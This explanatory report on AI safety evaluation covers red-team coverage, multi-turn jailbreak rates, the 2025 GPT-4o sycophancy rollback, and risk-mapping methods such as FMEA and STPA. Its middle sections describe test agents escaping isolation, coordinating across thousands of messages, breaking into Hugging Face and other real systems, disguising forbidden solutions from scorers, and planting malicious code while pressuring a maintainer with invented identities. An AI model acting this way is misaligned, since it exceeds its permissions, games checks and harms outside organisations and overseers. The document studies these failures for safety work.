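The three testers worked on overlapping subjects instead of dividing the work by harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 covers honesty, user wellbeing and the safety of agents, all of which the constitution also addresses. Many of the gaps therefore arose from how the testers examined the subjects they shared. Merging a privacy team with a bias team would not close such gaps if both kept sending single prompts.

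OpenAI's post *How we measure alignment* also describes several methods that the company uses on its own models: fixed tests for known failures, monitoring of real work, and auditor agents that search for new failures. Monitoring revealed an agent that had switched off security alerts because it thought an instruction not to send Slack messages covered those alerts. Auditor agents found models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost ones. When an auditor exposes a gap in the fixed tests, OpenAI checks the finding and builds a new test for it. The post doesn't give the number of failures that only one method found, so outsiders can't judge how much each method adds.

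### Two companies test each other's models

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's publicly released models and published the results that August. OpenAI tested Claude models for jailbreaks, hallucination and scheming (pursuing a hidden goal through deception). It also tested whether they followed the instruction hierarchy, the rule that a developer's instructions outrank a user's. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for sycophancy, self-preservation, whistleblowing, willingness to help with misuse, and the ability to undermine human oversight.

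OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 handled conflicting instructions well but resisted jailbreaks less well than its own reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. On difficult factual questions without web access, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more false statements. The Claude models would therefore be favoured by a test that counted only false statements, but could do worse than OpenAI's on one that counted only correct answers.

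Anthropic found o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own models overall, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. All the models except o3 showed some sycophancy, including Anthropic's own. A few months earlier, OpenAI had released a GPT-4o update without properly testing it for sycophancy. Exchanging tests before that release might have helped, since Anthropic had tests for sycophancy, but nobody knows whether they would have caught the update's particular fault.

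Each company probably chose subjects based on the tests it already had. Running the other company's tests is an easy way to fill some gaps where the two sets differ, but areas that both companies neglect will stay untested. Outsiders also can't tell how many of the findings were new to the company whose models were tested. The results are now old, since OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 when it published them.

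Outside testers have since gained more access. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. More access makes it easier to compare outside testers fairly with the company's own. If an outsider who can only send prompts misses something that an employee found in internal records, the cause may be limited access rather than skill or specialisation.

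NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that outside evaluators can bring specialist knowledge and think of new ways to probe a system. It also describes their relationship with the companies they assess as unequal, since they depend on those companies and may have conflicts of interest. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to get results that are informative beyond the settings tested.

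### Single prompts and conversations

The effect of the setting is easier to see when one tester examines the same models in several settings. Conley and Chang (2026) did this for Cisco with 15 commercial models in *Proprietary Problems*. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts, then made 6,986 attacks in total in conversations where the attacker could adapt to the model's answers. Cisco sells security products for AI, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models are unsafe without extra protection.

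Single-prompt attacks succeeded between 2.19% and 64.91% of the time, depending on the model, and attacks in conversation succeeded between 7.89% and 88.30% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 looked almost equally safe on single prompts, at 2.19% and 2.74%, but their rates in conversation were 11.16% and 24.68%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate rose from 18.10% on single prompts to 73.35% in conversation. A buyer who compared these models only on single prompts would not have seen how much they differed in conversation.

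Three versions of Amazon's Nova looked better in conversation than on single prompts, and Nova Lite's rate was almost 35 percentage points lower. This would be odd if only the length had changed, because an attacker with several turns could open with the same prompt that works on its own. The two tests probably also differed in what the attackers asked for or how they asked. Conley and Chang describe the comparison as not causal.

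The figures also come from only about 97 conversations per model, with almost five attacks in each. A difference of two or three points could easily be due to chance, but a difference of 55 points could not. Conley and Chang tested the models without the filters and instructions that companies often add to finished products, so the rates may be lower for products that have them.

*CompanionSafe* (2026), a test for AI companions, better isolates the effect of conversation length. One model plays a user with a set personality and situation, and the tested model plays the companion without being told it is being tested. The researchers generate all 1,300 dialogues separately at one, three, five and seven turns. Because the characters, situations and targeted harms stay the same, a change in the unsafe rate is easier to attribute to length.

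Even then, some increase comes from having more replies. If each reply had an independent 2% chance of being unsafe, a seven-turn conversation would have about a 13% chance of containing at least one unsafe reply. That risk matters to the user, but it would not show that pressure weakens the model. To find that out, a tester would have to check whether the seventh reply is riskier than the first.

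A change of settings can affect results as much as a change of length. Conley and Chang found that switching on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of conversational attacks by almost 45 percentage points in an otherwise identical test. In the 205-statement study, GPT-5.2 broke OpenAI's rules in 14 transcripts (7.1%) at low reasoning effort and seven (3.6%) at medium effort, a difference that chance could explain. A company that switches to a cheaper setting after the safety tests may be using the model in a form that nobody tested.

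In a small check, the same researchers gave two models a coding role and tools and tested them on 39 statements. Petri flagged 6 transcripts, compared with 14 without the role and tools, although the researchers had expected that working as a coding agent might weaken a model's good behaviour. They hadn't confirmed that the flagged transcripts contained real violations, and the scenarios changed along with the role, so the result is only a reason to test more agents.

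Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. OpenAI studied models that often reason about what an evaluator wants, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This surprised the company, since people usually worry that models behave better when they know someone is testing them. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though the rates they measured were wrong.

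Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) gives advice on designing tests with these problems in mind. It defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm, rather than its abilities. The harm can be unintended, as when someone asks for the dose of a medicine and gets a wrong answer. A test of whether a model knows enough biology to help build a weapon would not count under this definition, although developers need such tests too.

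According to Business Standard, Anthropic recommends having one AI model play the user so that each conversation can develop differently. Its example is a user who claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner, but is really preparing a romance scam. Each question may look harmless, so a judge has to read the whole conversation. The model being tested fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point.

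Anthropic also warns that AI judges can make mistakes, such as passing a harmful answer because it includes a warning. Ryan reports that Anthropic recommends checking judges against human experts and having both measurement specialists and people who know the subject design each test. A psychologist might decide what a good reply to a grieving user looks like, while a statistician decides how many conversations to run. In separate guidance, Anthropic suggests splitting a complicated judgement into several pass-or-fail questions and matching the test environment to the risk the tester wants to make a claim about.

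Anthropic's own tests show how hard the last piece of advice can be to follow. After incidents during testing, Anthropic temporarily stopped many evaluations that gave models internet access. This was sensible, but customers use models with internet access, so a precaution against one risk may have left an important condition of use less well tested. The recommendations come from Anthropic's experience, not from an experiment comparing teams that followed them with teams that didn't.

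### Estimating what nobody found

Comparing two testers' results shows failures that one found and the other missed, but there will be others that neither found. Capture-recapture estimation is a way to guess how many. Biologists developed it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then see how many of the next catch are marked.

Suppose tester A finds 20 failures and tester B, working separately, finds 15. Five are on both lists. B therefore found five of A's 20, or 25%. If B is equally good at finding the failures that A missed, B's 15 should also be about 25% of all the failures, so there are about 60:

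estimated total = A's finds × B's finds / shared finds = 20 × 15 / 5 = 60

Suppose tester A finds 20 failures in a model and tester B finds 15, including five that A also found. Multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap gives an estimated total of 20 × 15 / 5 = 60. Together they have found 30 different failures, which leaves about 30 that nobody has found. If they had shared only one, they would have found 34, and the estimated total would be 20 × 15 / 1 = 300. A small overlap suggests that each tester has sampled a small part of a large set of failures.

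The estimate is unstable when the overlap is small, because one more shared failure would cut the estimate from 300 to 150. Statisticians often use a corrected version that adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end. It gives 55 with five shared failures, with a standard error of about 14, and 167 with one shared failure, with a standard error of about 86. The error is still so large in the second case that even the estimate of 167 is little more than a sign that many failures remain.

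Engineers at AT&T's Bell Laboratories applied the method to software inspection in the early 1990s. Reviewers read the same document separately, and the engineers used the overlap between their lists of defects to help decide whether to inspect it again. In 2000, Lionel Briand and colleagues compared the method's estimates with the actual number of defects in inspected documents. They found that no version of the method was accurate enough with too few inspectors, and that the estimates could be much too low.

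When each team tests for a single harm, the estimate can be far too high. For example, a chatbot might have 45 failures, nearly all of them clearly about either privacy or security. The privacy team finds 20 and the security team finds 15, including one that both teams found, in which hidden instructions in an email make the chatbot reveal medical records. The formula estimates 300 failures in total, although there are only 45 and the teams have missed only 11. The teams found just one failure in common because they were looking for different kinds of failure. If they had found none in common, the formula would require division by zero and give no estimate.

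When testers look in the same places, shared easy finds have the opposite effect and make the estimate too low. Suppose a chatbot has 100 failures, of which 20 are easy to find and 80 are hard. Each of two testers has a 90% chance of finding any easy failure and a 10% chance of finding any hard one. On average, each finds 26, and they share 17, almost all of them easy. The formula gives 26 × 26 / 17, or about 40. Together the testers have found 35 different failures, so they might conclude that they are nearly finished, when 65 remain.

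This is the more likely error for two general red teams that begin with the same well-known jailbreaks. Adding testers helps because statisticians can then use methods that account for some failures being harder to find than others. But no method can count failures that every tester was certain to miss. If all the testers send only single prompts, the estimate leaves out failures that appear only after a long conversation, however many testers take part.

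AI testers also have to decide when two findings are the same failure. If one tester catches a model inventing a statistic and another catches it inventing a citation, they could record one failure mode or two. In the first example, a stricter judge who accepted only three of the five matches would raise the estimate from 60 to 100. The 205-statement study lacks the matched list needed for such an estimate. Its SURF totals count individual violations, and dozens of invented figures may come from one weakness.

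## Reported failures that existing tests did not look for

An estimate of how many failures remain doesn't identify them. Developers sometimes discover a failure only when a model misbehaves with users or does damage during a test. They have published detailed accounts of both. In 2025, a ChatGPT update flattered users, and in 2026, AI agents taking cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of real organisations.

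### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. It combined changes to how the model used people's feedback, its memory of earlier conversations and recent data. Users soon posted alarming replies from ChatGPT. In one case that Georgetown Law cites, a user wrote that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT reportedly answered that it was proud of the user for "speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully". By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

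OpenAI says it had tested the update with fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality. Its safety tests covered misuse and questions about suicide and health. Experienced staff also chatted with each new version, a step the company calls "vibe checks". Finally, a small number of users tried the update, and OpenAI looked at their ratings, which answers they preferred and how they used the update.

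Results from the fixed tests generally looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like the GPT-4o update. But no test before release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed it as a risk in the model for some time and OpenAI's Model Spec discourages it. OpenAI also had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Replacing these specialists with generalists would not have connected the research to release decisions.

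The user trial was a poor substitute for a sycophancy test because it relied on users' ratings, as the training did. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, a score that the model learns to increase. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened another signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their ratings can make a model sycophantic, and that model may then do well in a trial that relies on ratings. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

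OpenAI had not explicitly asked its expert testers to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. When some testers reported that something felt off, the company had to weigh this vague warning against favourable figures. It released the model and later said that this was the wrong call.

The decision may have seemed more reasonable at the time than it does in hindsight. OpenAI had released five major GPT-4o updates since the previous May, and it did not report how testers felt about the others. As with the red-team campaigns in Kaur's analysis, a complaint is strong evidence of a bad update only if complaints are much more common before bad updates than before good ones. If testers complained about most updates, the release is easier to defend.

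OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to let bad behaviour block a launch even when the only evidence was testers' judgement. It set no date for adding tests for emotional reliance, though by 2026 it was listing mental-health tests with simulated users for new models. Georgetown Law pointed out in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only broad summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them.

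Public datasets for testing sycophancy already existed, so the omission can't be explained by a complete lack of methods. But those datasets might still have missed this fault. Much of the research that Georgetown Law cites concerns models that agree with false statements or with a user's political views, and a model that corrects a user's arithmetic could still congratulate them on giving up their medication.

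### The attack on Hugging Face

The 2026 cases began with tests of a dangerous skill, finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure this skill, in isolated test environments. It switched off the filters that normally block such work because it wanted to measure its models' full ability. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

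In July, agents got around those controls. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

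The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test would score them. ExploitGym requires an agent to retrieve a hidden piece of information by exploiting one specified weakness, and the instructions warned that other approaches would fail. Exploiting the specified weakness may have been impossible for some tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Many agents had worked out the answer in a forbidden way and wanted to disguise this. The disguise would have gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the answer.

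The scorer did not check whether agents obeyed a rule they had received. It could also have credited a model with a skill the model had not shown, since an agent could submit the right answer without exploiting the specified weakness. OpenAI had software that monitored models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but did not run it on these tests.

The reports describe ExploitGym as a test of capability, and OpenAI later created a separate test of how often models compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. This supports much of the conclusion that OpenAI tested its models' skill and neglected their conduct towards the test environment. The broader conclusion is still an interpretation, because neither report establishes that OpenAI lacked tests of conduct elsewhere. The attack also depended on previously unknown software flaws and on OpenAI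 continuing the tests after earlier warnings.

In the new test, a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI gave it the instructions and surrounding software that customers normally get. Good behaviour in the finished product would therefore have been weak evidence that agents would behave well in the research setting, where they had neither the usual protections nor this monitoring.

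The outside investigation has its own limits. Wijk and his colleagues, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although agents running on that model had joined the attack. At OpenAI's request, they examined whether the nature of ExploitGym had contributed, and they concluded that impossible tasks drove agents to look widely for ways to cheat. Their agreed scope did not include how the behaviour arose in training. The main evidence on that is OpenAI's own review, which found that cheating and unauthorised probing had increased during training runs that contributed to the research model.

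### An open connection

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs, six of which had led to unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The models were taking part in capture-the-flag exercises, in which they try to break into a simulated system and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment.

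Neither company had noticed the incidents, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed them either, although the earliest dated from April. Anthropic found all three within a day of starting its review. The number of known incidents therefore depends partly on how hard people have looked, and a developer with no reported incidents may not have searched its records.

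Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. That fairly describes how the models reached the internet. Testing for more risks would not have prevented it, but checking the connection might have. A commentary for SC Media warns against presenting the misconfiguration and the escape from OpenAI's test environment as one story. The misconfiguration also led to several disclosures. An OpenAI model had attacked a real website during Irregular's tests, and Irregular later traced its customers' cases to the same underlying problem in one test scenario. Counting each company's announcement as a separate failure would overstate how often such failures occur.

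The three models behaved differently once they had the connection. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that its target was real, but carried on. Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real but convinced itself otherwise, then published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model eventually concluded that its target was real and stopped. If a test scores only whether a model retrieves the hidden information, a model that stops scores worse than one that continues. Anthropic cautions that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison of the three models.

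The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately allowed internet access in its tests, because a real attacker would have it. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of those actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

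AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. They relied on general security monitoring because AISI had no system for monitoring the test as it ran. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. OpenAI (2026) adds that the instructions named the networks agents could attack but did not explain how they could use the internet. Some instructions also wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed. These flaws can't fully explain the behaviour, because agents in other runs went out of bounds even though they had what they needed to solve the task.

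These figures are a poor guide to how often models misbehave. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but Anthropic does not report how many of the 141,006 had an open connection. At AISI, nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or about 21%, included unsanctioned actions. But one agent took most of those actions in a sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts and files that an earlier one had left behind, so the nine runs can't be treated as independent trials.

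### Unseen and overruled warnings

A failure can reach the public because nobody saw a warning, and a new test may help in that case. It can also reach the public because somebody saw a warning and the organisation went ahead anyway, in which case the organisation needed a better way to act on the information it had.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI's technical report gives enough dates to tell, for some of them, which of the two happened.

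| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages, and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know how significant the messages were |
| 27 June | Security responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
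| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of a shared internal service | OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security alert revealed unusual activity | OpenAI began stopping the runs, six days after the main attack on Hugging Face |

The advice on 27 June was a decision-making error. The responders had already connected the activity to the test and found that agents were exchanging messages through an internal service, so another test would have told them little they needed to know. The May observation was a communication failure because it did not give the people in charge in July a clear picture of the danger.

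Of the 2026 cases, these events may also come closest to showing a gap between specialists. The responders dealt with a security problem by closing weaknesses and removing exposed credentials. But there was also an alignment problem, because agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were cooperating to get around their instructions. OpenAI acknowledges that the alignment implications were not understood at the time. It does not blame the division between teams, and an overworked mixed team might have made the same mistake.

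OpenAI's later changes fit this reading. Automated alerts now go to both researchers and security engineers, and the company is writing clearer rules on which teams must respond and who can stop a run. After the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the company improved its monitors during the investigation, when it knew which behaviour to look for. If the current system includes those improvements, some of this result comes from hindsight.

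In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI overruled testers who felt that something was off, and the lack of a test for flattery made that easier. A measured increase in flattery would have been harder to dismiss than a feeling. But a rule that delayed release until someone had investigated such concerns might also have prevented the failure, without any new test. Researchers who count this case only as a coverage gap would overlook that simpler remedy.

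### Tests added after the event

Two months after its own incident, AISI published a test of similar behaviour. AISI calls it a new evaluation, and it measures how often models carry out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people use. It took place entirely in simulation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the results, with OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse switched off:

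| Model | Runs with a completed unsanctioned supply-chain attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

An ordinary test of cyber skill could count a completed attack as a success, but here it counts as a failure because the target was out of bounds. AISI then tried stricter instructions, which limited the agent to a list of local systems. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack on other targets, so unclear instructions can't explain all of the behaviour.

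The comparison is less simple because GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first, which the other two models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval. A human supervisor could have refused, so the rate might be lower in a workplace where someone answers such requests. AISI also warns that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

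OpenAI has widened its tests of how its models behave. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, it reports testing the model in realistic browsing and office environments for unauthorised transactions, excessive access and attempts to get around controls. OpenAI does not say that the Hugging Face incident prompted these tests, so they may have been in preparation before it.

A test based on a past incident is most useful for catching a repeat of that incident. AISI found information from earlier cases valuable for assessing models, which is a reason to consult incident databases when mapping possible failures. But it called the search for failures that no earlier model has shown "an urgent and open technical question".

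Known incidents also become less useful as tests once developers train models to avoid them. A model may pass because it has learned to handle that situation, and still misbehave in one that differs slightly. It therefore matters whether a developer designed a test before or after the training. Six days after publishing its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revised it to identify which alignment tests it had built after training. The revision also clarified how its honeypot test, which gives a model a tempting opportunity to misbehave, related to the training and to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI added that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

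## Ways to map possible failures before testing

Tests based on past incidents can catch repeats, but developers would rather identify a failure before it hurts anyone. Engineers, regulators and AI researchers have several procedures for identifying possible failures in advance. Some start with published lists of harms, and others with a system's parts or the decisions that people and software make. Each produces a map of possible failures that testers can compare with their existing tests.

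Suppose a chain of clinics offers patients a chatbot that answers questions about symptoms and medicines. The chatbot has a memory, so it can recall in June an allergy a patient mentioned in March. It can also book, move and cancel appointments through the clinics' calendar software. It has instructions not to diagnose and to tell anyone with an emergency to call an ambulance. Its developers have not yet mapped its possible failures, but they plan to test for false medical statements, jailbreaks, and worse answers for some groups of patients.

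### Borrowing a list of risks

The quickest way to extend that plan is to use an existing list of risks. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) built *The AI Risk Repository* at MIT by combining other people's lists. They screened 7,945 records for documents that classify AI risks, and experts suggested more. The first version, in August 2024, had about 770 entries from 43 documents, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025). The March 2026 version has 1,725 entries from 74 documents.

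The repository contains far fewer than 1,725 different harms because the documents overlap. They also use the same words for different things. "Privacy" may mean that a model leaks personal details from its training data or that a government watches its citizens. To make the entries comparable, Slattery and colleagues classified them in two ways. The first classification records whether a person or an AI system causes the risk, whether the cause is intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after release. The second sorts harms into seven domains, such as misinformation, and 24 subdomains.

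Slattery and colleagues suggest using the 24 subdomains as a checklist. The clinics' developers would find at least three problems their plan omits. The chatbot could reveal one patient's health data to another, an attacker could break into the calendar, and a patient with crushing chest pain could ask the chatbot for advice instead of calling an ambulance. The developers could also rule out some subdomains, such as weapons development, and write down why.

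The 74 documents in the repository covered an average of only eight risk subdomains, and none covered more than 20. A developer who borrows a single document's list will therefore probably miss many risks. Only 7% of the documents covered risks from several AI systems interacting. That figure doesn't show how much those risks matter, because the repository has no information on severity or likelihood.

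A more serious limit for a clinic is that Slattery and colleagues excluded single-sector lists from the repository. They acknowledge that someone working on medical diagnosis might do better with a specialised list. They also haven't tested whether outsiders would sort new risks in the same way. One developer might file a forgotten allergy under poor reliability and another under overreliance.

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) bases its list of risks on policies instead of research. It covers eight government policies from the EU, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine AI companies. The researchers extracted every risk by hand, without language models, and grouped them on four levels of increasing detail, with 4, 16, 45 and 314 categories. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) turns the same categories into a benchmark.

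The total of 314 should be read with care because 132 of the categories are combinations. Sixty discrimination categories combine three activities with 20 protected characteristics, and another 72 categories combine ways of violating privacy with types of data. The combinations are still useful prompts for a tester. For example, "health data" and "location data" appear separately, and the clinics' chatbot handles both if it suggests the nearest branch.

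AIR 2024 also draws the developers' attention to medical advice, which falls under "advice in heavily regulated industries". OpenAI's policy at the time prohibited tailored medical advice without review by a qualified professional, so a clinic using its model could have violated the policy even if the answers were accurate. But company policies mainly describe what users may not do, so a chatbot that forgets an allergy breaks none of these rules. AIR 2024 also leaves out the frameworks that companies use to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release.

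NIST's generative AI profile, published in July 2024, takes a simpler approach. It lists 12 risks and suggests actions for managing them. One risk concerns the value chain, meaning the parts a developer gets from other companies. Reading about it would remind the clinics that their model's supplier or their calendar's maker could change something without telling them.

| | MIT AI Risk Repository | AIR 2024 | NIST profile |
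|---|---|---|---|
| Main categories | 7 domains, 24 subdomains | 4 levels, with 314 categories on the most detailed | 12 risks |
| Environmental damage | A subdomain | No group on the two broadest levels | One of the 12 |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's | A subdomain | No group on the two broadest levels | Not a separate risk |
| Advice in regulated fields such as medicine | Not a separate subdomain | A third-level category | Not a separate risk |

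Some differences are political. AIR 2024 includes "disrupting social order", which only Chinese rules and companies mentioned, and describes some of the related requirements as censorship. Covering more categories is therefore not always better. Other differences reveal omissions. None of the companies' policies mentioned the disempowerment of workers, although a US executive order did. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the revocation doesn't reduce the harm to a receptionist who loses her job to the chatbot.

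### Taking the system apart

The clinics can learn little from a list of harms about how their own software could cause them. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which engineers have used since the 1940s, starts from the system's parts. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) describes the steps. For each function, analysts write down how it could fail, what would result, why it might fail, and which checks would detect the failure. They then score severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, and multiply the scores to get a risk priority number.

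Here are three rows for the clinics' chatbot, with invented scores:

| Function | Failure | Effect | Cause | Severity × likelihood × difficulty of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remember allergies | A penicillin allergy disappears from memory | The chatbot says amoxicillin is suitable | Software that shortens old conversations drops the detail | 9 × 4 × 8 = 288 |
| Keep patients' records apart | Two people's details end up in one record | A mother sees her daughter's questions about contraception | The family shares an account | 7 × 5 × 8 = 280 |
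| Book appointments | The calendar doesn't save the booking | The patient arrives and has no appointment | The connection times out, and the chatbot treats silence as success | 6 × 3 × 5 = 90 |

All three rows would fit somewhere in the MIT repository's 24 subdomains. But a tester who reads the first row would know to mention an allergy, let the software shorten the conversation and then ask about amoxicillin. The subdomain name "lack of capability or robustness" is too general to suggest that test.

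The priority numbers are less reliable than the rows. If another analyst's scores for the allergy failure differed by one point each, the product could be anywhere from 168 to 450. The multiplication can also rank a failure that could kill someone but is rare and easy to detect (which might score 10 × 2 × 2 = 40) below a common double booking (3 × 6 × 3 = 54). A sensible developer would look at every high-severity failure, whatever its product.

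*Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) bases its likelihood scores on how often a failure occurs, from fewer than 0.01% of cases to more than 5%. It warns that the scores are often subjective and that the final number can vary widely, and it recommends that people from several professions do the scoring together. Nobody has these frequencies for a new chatbot yet, so its first likelihood scores will be guesses.

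AI systems can also fail in ways that an analysis of components could easily miss. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) therefore extends FMEA to failures that come from data, models, tools, human organisations, attacks and governance. One example is an unclear escalation path. At the clinics, the chatbot might correctly flag a suicidal message for a nurse on a Saturday, but nobody reads it because each branch thinks another is checking the flags.

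Rismani and colleagues tried FMEA on a system that generates images from text. They interviewed eight people who developed or evaluated such systems and held workshops with 15 artists who used them. They then analysed how developers filter the training data and combine the model with safety filters, and how artists use the product.

The researchers identified 22 failure modes for the data filters alone, 12 of which had clear social or ethical consequences. One was that a filter meant to remove other languages could also remove new English words. Because new words often come from marginalised groups, the system might then serve artists from those groups badly. As far as they knew, nobody had reported this failure before. They found it without access to the model's inner workings, by asking what would happen if a filter removed the wrong things.

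### When every part works

FMEA is less suited to accidents in which nothing breaks. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed in the late 2000s, is a method for finding unsafe interactions between parts that work as designed.

Analysts first identify the losses they want to prevent and the conditions, called hazards, that could lead to them. For the clinics, one loss is a patient's death or injury, and one hazard is a patient with an emergency waiting for a routine appointment.

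Next they draw the system as a set of control loops. In one loop, the chatbot is the controller and the patient's access to care is the process it controls. Booking an appointment is a control action, and the patient's messages and the calendar's confirmations are feedback. The chatbot's memory and the current conversation make up its process model, which is the controller's representation of the situation.

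The third step is to ask how each control action could be unsafe. For appointments, the answers might be:

| How the action goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller takes it when it shouldn't | The chatbot books a routine appointment for someone who needs an ambulance |
| The controller doesn't take it | The chatbot keeps answering questions about a lump and never offers an appointment |
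| The timing or order is wrong | The chatbot cancels the old appointment before it has found a new one, and no slots are left |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The chatbot books the first of three follow-up visits and then stops |

Finally, analysts look for causes. Suppose a patient complained of heartburn last year, and the chatbot has a record of it. Today he mentions a burning pain in his chest. The chatbot gives him accurate information about heartburn and books an appointment for Thursday. He takes the Thursday appointment as a sign that the pain can wait. The receptionist sees only a name and a time, so she has no reason to call him.

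The memory was accurate, the booking went through, and the information about heartburn was correct. An FMEA could easily miss this failure because every function worked. The loop also suggests remedies, such as having the chatbot ask about urgent symptoms before every booking and having the calendar show the receptionist the reason for the visit. Testers now know to fill the memory with a harmless explanation before they describe an emergency.

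In the text-to-image study, Rismani and colleagues also applied STPA to the same three stages. They found some of the same problems as with the FMEA, including the loss of new English words. They also found problems between people, such as the team responsible for ethical requirements handing them to the product team too late. No test of a model would find this kind of gap between specialists.

These results show that the method can work on an AI product, but they don't measure how much it misses. The researchers did the analyses themselves, and none had ten years of experience in safety engineering. They describe the results as illustrations, not a complete analysis. Each method took the lead author 10 to 12 hours per stage, or 60 to 72 hours for all six analyses, not counting the interviews and workshops. A chain of clinics can spare that time, but the process may be too slow for a company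 that changes its product every week.

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapted STPA to AI more fully and tried it on three systems. One warns doctors of possible sepsis in premature babies, one adjusts insulin doses for people with diabetes, and one generates images for storyboards. The paper found that the basic steps still worked, but it made three changes that matter for the clinics.

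They broadened the losses to include privacy, autonomy and other social harms. They also allowed for a component's role to change. An early-warning system is supposed to advise doctors, but if a hospital requires doctors to follow it, the system effectively controls them. The clinics' chatbot would gain similar control over patients if the clinics closed their telephone lines and patients could book only through it. Finally, they added causes that arise when a system's abilities change after the analysis. For example, an update might make the chatbot better at explaining test results, leading patients to rely on it for a task that nobody checked.

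The same person led the analyses of all three systems. She checked the hazards against published research and with experts, which helps show that they are plausible but not that the list is complete.

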